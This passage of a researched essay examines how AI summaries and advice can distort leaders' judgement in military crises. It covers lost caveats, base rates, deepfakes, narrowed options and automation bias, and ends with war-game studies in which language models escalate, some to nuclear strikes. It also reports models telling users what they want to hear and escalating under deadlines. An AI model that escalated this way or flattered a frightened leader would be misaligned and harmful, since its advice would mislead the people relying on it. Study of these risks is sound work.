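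In a crisis, the most worrying of these changes is from description to recommendation, as when "the brigades are moving" becomes "forces must deploy". It was also the rarest, and appeared in no more than 5% of the older models' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every departure from the original as an error, although a broader conclusion may sometimes be justified.

The way an analyst expresses doubt may affect whether an AI summary keeps it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that compression tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A summary could therefore be more likely to drop "this looks thin to me" than "we assess with low confidence", though the study did not test intelligence reports.

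Models also tend to understate disagreement. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) found that when historical accounts contradict each other, ordinary requests for a summary encourage models to resolve the conflict, whereas instructions to preserve it produce more neutral text. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that models may drift towards a "spurious consensus" when they combine conflicting scientific evidence.

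The attaché in the invented case is the sort of source that could get lost this way. But he may be wrong, and a summary that gave every doubt equal space would also mislead the president. A good summary has to show which disagreements would change the decision, which is harder than listing them all.

In *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence*, a presentation for a NATO research meeting, Atkinson (2026) argues that a fluent, coherent story can hide ambiguity and lead readers to settle on a conclusion too soon, even if nothing in it is invented. Atkinson, a researcher with a military background, considers this especially dangerous in managing escalation, but he does not test his argument.

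Drafting a plausible report is also much easier than producing reliable intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research in the field and set a standard for finished reports: readers can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels are accurate, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors. None of the papers in the review demonstrated a language model system that fully met this standard.

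### Tone and order

A summary can change the tone of a text as well as its content. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that the sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested. Most of these models were small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*), so the rate may not apply to current systems.

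*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer models, measured this by using another language model to label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. It counted a change whenever the two labels differed. The sources were 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews.

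All four models changed the sentiment of news interviews from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of summaries, depending on the model) more often than from neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). In a crisis, these changes could lead to a missed warning just as easily as a false alarm.

The researchers also checked whether summaries favoured the beginning of a text. They divided each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar the summary was to each. In 10.12% of cases in the final study, the summary was noticeably more similar to the first part.

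Favouring the opening of a text is not always a mistake, because many writers put the main point first. But crisis reports may reach a model in the order they arrived, and a satellite can detect moving tanks before anyone has had time to find an innocent explanation. In that case, a model that favours the opening would give the alarming report more weight than the later explanation. This is an inference from how reports arrive, and the study did not test it.

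### What a probability on a screen means

In the invented case, the president's "80 per cent confidence" measures only how closely the movement resembles earlier ones. Among other things, such a figure could also mean that 80 per cent of past alerts with that score turned out to be real, which is what a president would most like to know.

The confidence score that a language model attaches to its own output could also distort the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model that extracts facts from a report about a cyberattack and assigns a confidence of 0.90 to the name of the hacking group and 0.20 to the software flaw the group used. An analyst who sees only these numbers cannot tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

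Asking a model to state its confidence in words does not solve this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe, when a leader would most need an explanation.

Even an honestly reported, well-tested detection rate does not give the probability of an attack. That probability also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks occur in comparable situations, before considering the new evidence. Suppose 1% of comparable troop movements are preparations for an attack. The software detects 95% of real preparations and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless movements.

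Out of 10,000 such movements, 100 are real preparations, and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That makes 590 alerts, of which only 95 are real, or about 16%:

P(attack | alert) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The software gives the right answer for 95% of all movements, so a summary could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A reader could easily take this to mean that an attack is 95% likely.

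A second system can help a lot if its errors are independent, so that a false alarm from one system does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. With the same error rates, the second system would flag about 90 of the 95 real cases and 25 of the 495 false ones. An attack would be about 78% likely when both systems flagged a movement. But a second system that repeats all the first one's errors would flag the same 590 movements and add no information.

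| Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| No alert yet, base rate only | 1% |
| One system raises an alert | 16% |
| An independent second system also raises an alert | 78% |
| The second system raises an alert, but it repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 27% |
| The second system raises an alert, but it repeats all of the first one's errors | 16% |
| An independent second system examines the movement and raises no alert | 1% |

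Real systems probably share some errors. Two programs that analyse the same satellite image will both miss anything hidden by cloud, and two language models may have been trained on much of the same text. Agreement between two systems therefore means little unless the reader knows what evidence each one used.

The table also shows how much it can matter when a summary omits contrary evidence. If an independent second system examines the movement and raises no alert, that result offsets the first alert and the probability falls back to 1%. A president whose summary mentioned only the alert would still estimate 16%.

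The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows precisely for a particular border because attacks are rare and analysts may disagree about which earlier situations are comparable. If the two countries have been threatening each other for weeks, 10% might be a better starting point than 1%, and the probability of an attack after a single alert would then be about 68%. With a base rate of 0.1%, it would be only about 2%.

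Even a 16% chance of invasion is alarming and may justify some precautions. How likely an attack should be before a leader acts depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from failing to act before a real attack.

### Synthetic falsehoods in the feed

These calculations assume that the reports are genuine. Someone can plant a fake image or recording by posting it online, where other accounts and news outlets may repeat it. If software that monitors public sources counts each copy as a separate source, one fake can look like several independent confirmations.

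During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that his country had lost two fighter jets. Bellingcat, a group that investigates online images and videos, identified it as a deepfake made from footage of an earlier press conference. By then it had hundreds of thousands of views on X, and several Indian news outlets had reported the false admission as real.

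There is no public evidence that the video influenced a decision by either government. Pakistan's commanders would have known whether they had lost the jets, and India's presumably had radar and reports from their pilots. A fake that leaders could not quickly check, such as a forged order to prepare for an attack, would be more dangerous.

A different fake from the same conflict did reach a senior politician. Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had praised the Pakistani air force as the king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that the front page behind this claim was fake. A forger could have made it with or without AI. Dar spoke several days after the ceasefire, so his mistake could not have affected the decision to stop fighting.

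Summaries can make fakes harder to catch by leaving out where a claim came from. In Kumar's disaster reports, the AI-written versions gave details such as the date and the issuing organisation less often than those written by professionals. This held for all five disasters, whichever model judged them. An official who reads "Pakistan's military admits losing two jets" has little reason to doubt it, but adding "according to a video on X" might prompt the official to call someone to check.

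## How a summary changes the options its readers consider

A president who overestimates the danger because of a misleading summary may still act sensibly if an adviser has proposed a sensible option. Without such a proposal, the president may act badly even after judging the danger correctly.

A summary can remove an option from consideration without giving a reason against it. It can define the problem so that the option no longer counts as an answer, provide an initial list of options that later discussion never goes beyond, or make the option look too slow. In the invented case of the two brigades, the three lines on the president's screen had all three effects. They changed the question from what the brigades were doing to how to hold the river crossings, so telephoning the other capital no longer counted as an answer. They named only one response, so the discussion was about how many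 divisions to send. The six-hour deadline also made waiting two hours for the next satellite pass look reckless.

Experiments give this account some support, but in several of them AI help led people to consider more. No participant was a national leader or faced a real crisis.

### What a missing option costs

Suppose the president can strike the brigades first, put the army on public alert, quietly check what the brigades are doing, or wait. The scores below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

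| Option | Cost if an attack is planned | Cost if it is only an exercise | Expected cost at a 20% chance of attack | Expected cost at an 80% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 40 | 100 | 88 | 52 |
| Public alert | 50 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Quiet verification | 55 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

An option's expected cost is the sum of its two possible costs, each multiplied by the chance that it will arise. If the true chance of an attack is 20%, quiet verification has an expected cost of 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 15, the lowest of the four. It costs slightly more than an alert if an attack is coming, because checking delays preparations, but very little if the brigades are on exercise.

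Now suppose that the summary overstates the chance of attack as 80%, leaves out the option to verify, or does both. The president picks whichever listed option appears least harmful.

| Summary | President's choice | Expected cost at the true 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chance, all four options | Quiet verification | 15 |
| Chance overstated, all four options | Quiet verification | 15 |
| Correct chance, verification missing | Wait | 20 |
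| Chance overstated, verification missing | Public alert | 34 |

Exaggeration alone does no harm here, because verification still appears to have the lowest expected loss at 80%, though by a small margin. Omission alone adds 5 to the expected loss. Together they add 19, because a president who thinks an attack is likely and sees no way to check will not simply wait.

Verification protects the president against exaggeration because it has the lowest expected loss for any chance of attack between 10% and about 83%. Without that option, the president switches from waiting to a public alert once the estimated chance passes 37.5%, so a much smaller exaggeration can change the decision. Even with all four options listed, a summary that put the chance at 90% would make a first strike appear to have the lowest expected loss, although its true expected loss is 88.

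A false deadline can do as much damage as an omission. A president who believes that checking would leave no time to defend the crossings will put the loss from checking, if an attack is coming, at 100 instead of 55. Checking then looks no better than waiting if an attack is coming and slightly worse if it isn't, so the president will drop it whatever the odds of an attack. If the deadline were real, the president would be right to drop it.

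This formal model uses invented losses, so it shows how the two errors can combine, but not how often they do in practice. If the true chance of attack were 5%, for example, waiting would be the best choice and the missing option would make no difference.

### Defining the problem

Someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can list responses. If they decide it is an attack, the obvious responses are military, but if they decide it is an unexplained troop movement, finding out more is also an option.

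*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomized trial with 305 MBA students. A language model helped some students starting while they were still defining a strategic problem, and helped others only to generate and evaluate ideas. AI help increased the number of alternatives students produced, but the alternatives became less strategically focused only when the model had also helped define the problem.

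The researchers suggest that the model's early contribution created "cognitive anchors" that constrained the later search. They based this explanation on their results, so the trial did not test it. Less focus also differs from fewer options. A president with ten scattered proposals has a different problem from one who sees two versions of the same deployment. The trial is stronger evidence that the timing of AI help matters than that AI reduces the number of options.

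Experienced analysts can adopt a model's framing too. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment that gave AI agents randomly chosen preferences about how to analyse data, such as which outcome to measure and which population to study. Expert analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of these choices. Because the preferences were random, better judgement by the agents cannot explain this. But some analysts would presumably have made the same choice anyway, so the agents probably changed far fewer than 86% of the decisions.

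An intelligence analyst makes a similar choice when deciding whether to compare the two brigades with past invasions or past exercises. If software selects the comparison first, the analyst may never compare this movement with last autumn's.

Adding an option to a badly framed problem can help, but perhaps less when lives are at risk. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took moral dilemmas with two possible answers and added a compromise and an answer that reframed the problem. These additions substantially changed what people and language models chose, and both often preferred the compromise. But they rarely chose either addition when human safety was at stake, which the researchers interpret as a preference for more decisive judgements. Decision-makers may therefore not choose "check first" even if an adviser adds it to a list of military responses.

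### Staying close to the first answer

People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers who study advice often measure its influence like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An adviser might first put the chance of an attack at 30%, see an AI estimate of 80%, and settle on 55%. The adviser has moved 25 of the 50 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

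Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested AI's influence on 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. In each round they had a time limit for half of the images.

AI help generally improved the estimates, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without it accepted the AI's wrong prediction. This is a form of *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

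The AI prediction influenced the experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own earlier judgements did. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, although it need not be a mistake. They note that it is generally rational to move an estimate about halfway towards good, independent advice, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The experts' readiness to use the AI may be part of why their estimates improved.

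The experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. They did not accept wrong predictions more often under time pressure, but when they accepted one, their answers were further from the truth. The evidence from other tasks is mixed, and some studies have found that people rely less on automation under time pressure. The experts who had more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

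The INSEAD researchers propose something like anchoring on a list, where people keep thinking of variations on what it already contains. The pathology experiment cannot confirm this because it concerned a tumour percentage, and people can anchor on a number without losing any options.

### AI help when time is short

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* comes closer to the conditions of a crisis, although its subject is start-up companies. The researchers analysed the answers of 348 people who had made business strategy decisions. Each person watched pitch videos for two start-ups from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of both, and predicted which would be more successful. One company had already succeeded and the other had failed.

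Participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and whether they had only three minutes to evaluate each company.

| | No time limit, no AI | No time limit, AI | Time limit, no AI | Time limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of categories considered | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average number of points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
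| Participants who picked the successful company | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

The categories were broad topics such as costs, market size and funding, counted separately for each company. AI help added more than five categories to the average list when people had no time limit, and about one when they did. People who used AI also wrote less about each category.

Their predictions did not improve significantly. The rise from 54% to 65% under time pressure could be chance (p = .08), though a larger experiment might show that it is real. All the participants judged the same two companies, so a different pair could have produced a different result.

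Part of the gain in breadth came from the design. The researchers told the chatbot to organize its pros and cons by criteria from earlier studies, and they took their scoring categories from the same studies. Participants could have copied a balanced list without thinking about it much. When they used AI, they also remembered fewer of their own points and felt less ownership of their lists.

AI help made people feel more rushed, which is the most worrying result for a crisis. Among people with a time limit, average perceived time pressure rose from 4.3 without AI to 5.6 with it. It rose even among those without a time limit. An AI briefing might therefore make leaders feel short of time by giving them more to read, even if it contains no false deadline.

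This experiment measured how many considerations people weighed when choosing between two companies, not how many courses of action they could think of. A leader might know many facts about an approaching brigade and still consider only whether to send troops.

### Trusting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Military training may protect people from some bad advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022 and were aged 25 or under with some university education.

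Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their answer.

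The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which they rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds. Cadets were still less than half as likely to make the mistake.

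Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning their trust matched the system's reliability more closely. The evidence for this is mixed. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, whereas the public hardly responded to this. But the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. They also changed their answers less often in general, which may explain some of their resistance to bad advice.

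*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's output when relying on it would be better. Kahn and colleagues attribute this error to the crew of the *Vincennes*. In the experiment, it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the researchers note that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

It is also unclear whether training explains the difference between the groups. Cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The 236 cadets were volunteers from a group of 529, and none had yet commanded troops in a war.

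Everyone in the experiment always saw both possible answers, which is the more basic limit for studying the options people consider. This kind of experiment can test whether people choose badly between the options they are shown, but not what happens when the right option is missing.

### Options that never reach the screen

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that missing options are a separate problem from automation bias. In his account of automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommends it. In what he calls the triage trap, the system has already discarded the other targets, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one that remains.

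A sceptical commander may doubt the target on the screen but cannot compare it with one that the software removed, so telling commanders to be more sceptical would not solve this problem. Talbert thinks that software could also remove options in intelligence analysis and crisis decisions. He blames military organizations more than the software, because organizations that reward speed will treat any search for alternatives as a delay.

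His examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it. He cites the American Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but acknowledges that they could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. He also cites reports that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets from the Lavender system, but notes that these reports are disputed. Kahn and colleagues think that early claims of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept.

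Talbert's most direct example comes from a training exercise where he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a man on the opposing team left by a side exit with his head down and wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority because he did not match what it had learned to look for. Another sensor later suggested that he had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognized his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage still existed and the other sensor had provided a reason to check it.

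A language model that shortens a list of forty possible responses to three might also drop a good one partly because it came thirty-fifth. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models chose less accurately as the number of candidates grew, and that they favoured candidates near the beginning of the list. Dividing the candidates into smaller groups and changing their order made the choices much more reliable. The tasks were text-only and mostly in English, and each had one right answer, unlike most decisions in a crisis.

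People also have to filter options for leaders, because no president can read every report or proposal. Even without software choosing their options, Kennedy and his advisers talked mostly about military action on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy could ask his staff what they had left out, and a leader could find out what an AI system left out, as long as the system keeps a record of what it discarded and someone has time to read it.

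### Scenarios that feel like forecasts

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, worries about what AI-generated scenarios add to a leader's picture of a crisis. Forecasting uses past data to estimate how likely an event is. Strategic foresight uses tools such as war games to imagine several possible futures, so that leaders will be less surprised by what happens. Johnson argues that generative AI blurs the two, because it can invent a detailed future, illustrate it vividly and attach a probability to it. He calls the result *synthetic foresight*.

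A leader may treat an imagined future as a prediction. Johnson thinks a precise number can make one interpretation look objective and the alternatives look weak. Frightening images can also make events seem to move faster than they do, so leaders may feel they have to act at once. If a system keeps generating scenarios in which a naval patrol leads to nuclear war, planners may start to treat that outcome as normal, however unlikely it is.

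Johnson illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. A system called Starfire puts the chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours at 82%, and displays the paths the missiles might take. One officer suggests that China may be holding a drill or sending a warning, and another points out that diplomatic channels are still open. The admiral watches the countdown, says that they cannot afford another Pearl Harbor, and the Americans raise their alert level. (China's reaction then seems to confirm the forecast, which is a matter of escalation rather than of options.)

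The diplomatic channels stay open throughout the story, but the admiral stops considering them a serious response. This kind of narrowing differs from Talbert's, in which the commander never sees the alternative.

Johnson bases his argument on theory, earlier research on intelligence failures, and two short stories that he wrote with help from language models, including ChatGPT. He does not test whether vivid scenarios reduce how many options people consider. In Keinan's experiment, the threat of electric shocks led students to answer before looking at all the alternatives, so scenarios could plausibly have the same effect if they are frightening enough. But planners have long used scenarios to broaden their thinking, and a system that showed the admiral a drill, a warning and an attack in equal detail might have made all three easier to take seriously. Johnson says that the dangers are not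 inevitable, and that AI could support restraint under the right conditions.

### The case for AI as a source of options

Experts who imagined themselves in a crisis with an AI adviser did not simply obey it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Chivvis and Kavanagh gave technology and regional experts a scenario in which China blockaded Taiwan, along with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

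The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The assistant became another source of advice they had to assess before they could trust it, and Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down. Leaders might lose more time working out whether a video was a deepfake, or whether an adversary's move came from a person or a machine.

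Slower decisions give people more time to look for options, but they may not use it that way. A group could spend an hour questioning how an AI system works without considering any option the system didn't propose. Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge that delay can also let an adversary take the initiative.

Leaders may benefit more directly from asking an AI system to challenge the plan they prefer, suggest unusual ideas, or check that they have considered every major alternative. This could keep a group from fixing on the first proposal it hears.

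The same system could make a group agree too quickly. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and junior analysts might hesitate to contradict either. The agency that builds the system could also influence the options. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect well-funded departments to have the best tools, which could give the Pentagon more influence than the State Department. The assistant in their exercise proposed military actions, so even experts who examined all its advice carefully might not have found a diplomatic option in it.

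The exercise was a simulation without a comparison group. Its participants were not leaders and did not use a real AI system, and they may have been more curious about the technology than a president would be in a crisis. Still, the exercise shows that people who know the subject do not automatically defer to an AI adviser.

The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's detached analysis could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand the other side and see more room for restraint. According to *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of their article, AI could improve data analysis and help decision-makers work out an adversary's possible motives.

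A leader who fears an attack may see only aggression in a troop movement. An AI system does not share that fear, and its summary could include other explanations, such as that the other government is frightened too or is trying to look strong to its own public. Each explanation suggests a different response. If the other side is frightened, for example, a private assurance might work better than sending more troops.

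Holmes and Wheeler propose that AI help leaders empathize, while people keep control of the decision. They do not claim that a machine can feel empathy, and they accept that it experiences neither fear nor trust. But detached analysis can be wrong, and language models tend to agree with their users. A frightened leader who asks for evidence of an attack could receive a calm, well-written list of reasons to expect one, and become more frightened.

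The policy institutes Chatham House and RUSI also see possible benefits. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that if AI in early warning and surveillance gave leaders more time, it could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Johnson cites reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, reducing the risk of mistaking routine movements for nuclear preparations. This is the closest example to a real case on either side of the argument, but it concerns the interpretation of evidence, and its effect on any leader's options is unknown.

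One experiment suggests that AI can broaden a group's discussion without changing its decision much. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model guided group discussions but did not recommend an answer. It made more information available and encouraged groups to discuss the options more evenly. However, the researchers think it may not have meaningfully changed how people weighed that information. They also warn that discussing every option evenly may be a poor use of limited time, when a group should quickly drop any option that is clearly worse than another.

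### When AI help widens the options and when it narrows them

The experiments and the Cuban case both suggest that AI help is more likely to widen the range of options when people have time to use it. The start-up experiment is the clearest evidence, because the same chatbot added far less under a three-minute limit. AI therefore has more chance to help in a blockade that lasts weeks than in a missile warning that lasts minutes. For a missile warning, the main benefit would have to come earlier, from software that detects the launch sooner or rules out a false alarm.

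Forming their own view before they see the system's also seems to help people. The INSEAD trial and the pathology experiment both suggest this, although neither tested a threat of war. An adviser who has already written down "this could be an exercise" is more likely to notice that the summary leaves that possibility out.

What people ask AI for probably also matters. A request for the best response gives them one proposal to approve or reject, whereas a request for several explanations and a response to each gives them alternatives to compare. Talbert favours using AI to raise alternatives, as do Chivvis and Kavanagh, but this is still an argument rather than a tested result. The start-up experiment shows that a longer list can leave people overloaded and no better at judging what will happen.

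Decision-makers are most likely to consider fewer options when a system they trust proposes only one response, they have a short deadline, and they cannot see what the system left out. Training may help with part of this problem, if it is the reason the cadets followed bad advice less often. But an officer who correctly rejects the system's only proposal still has to think of another one before the deadline.

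## What language models choose and recommend in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI proposals in a crisis lean towards force or restraint by having language models play national leaders in simulated war games. In some games the models escalated readily, even to nuclear weapons, while in others they defused the crisis. Differences in the games' rules and wording could explain much of the disagreement. In all the main studies the models made the decisions themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about AI advice than they first seem.

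### Eight countries and fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries, loosely modelled on real powers, for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences before the next day began.

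In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat (70B) and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated even in a neutral scenario that began without any attacks.

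GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models, as Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Rivera and colleagues reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because it did not represent the models that companies release. They also warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results.

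These models are now old, and the study matters mainly because later researchers copied its design or reacted to it.

### Nuclear crises between three newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

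On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose their actions at the same time.

The models chose from an escalation ladder, a list of actions in order of severity that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They saw a description of each action but not its numerical value.

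| Part of the ladder | Number of options | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender; propose a ceasefire; make a symbolic gesture |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| Pressure and conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protest formally; impose sanctions; fight an all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration; hit a military target with a tactical weapon |
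| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Attack a military base in the enemy's homeland; threaten its cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The next table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
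|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, refers to. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95%. In Payne's paper, at least one side signalled in every game, both sides signalled in 95%, and 95% reached the level he labels tactical use. Each 95% figure represents 20 of the 21 games. The one game that did not reach tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear warning.

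The label "tactical use" is slightly misleading because Payne applies it to any action with a value of 450 or more, including two threats to attack cities, valued at 850 and 950. A game could therefore count even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Random accidents could also push a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps, and 86% of games had at least one accident. The 95% figure may therefore overstate how often a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

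Accidents explain the most alarming figure for GPT-5.2, which never chose strategic nuclear war. It chose a final nuclear warning once and a series of tactical strikes once, and accidents turned both into all-out attacks. Gemini was the only model that chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though a losing model might fight less hard. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of their choices. The concessions were on the list every turn, so including a peaceful option was not enough to get a model to choose it.

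### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Times it led a country | 6 | 8 |
| Reached the level for tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
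| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, while its opponents took territory. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

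In another deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, it nevertheless chose the series of tactical strikes that an accident turned into all-out war.

The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the scenarios differed too. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power between states. The deadline games included a threat to overthrow the government and a crisis in which each side was told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini in five of its eight deadline games against other models, but in only one of its four open-ended ones.

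Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. This would support the idea that time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior, but he gives no figures for those rounds, and his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's actions, however, barely changed under deadlines.

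In the invented case of the two brigades, an official might paste the line about deploying within six hours into a request for possible responses. If GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines carries over to advice, which Payne did not test, the false deadline could push the model's suggestions towards force as well as put pressure on the president.

His first-strike scenario comes closer to testing how models react to an alarming briefing. Both sides read that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. In a game against GPT-5.2, which had issued repeated nuclear warnings, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. In a different game, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, citing another part of the briefing that rated confidence in the intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. Claude later escalated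 and won, but its first move depended on the kind of caveat that a one-directional summary leaves out.

### Models that talked about stability

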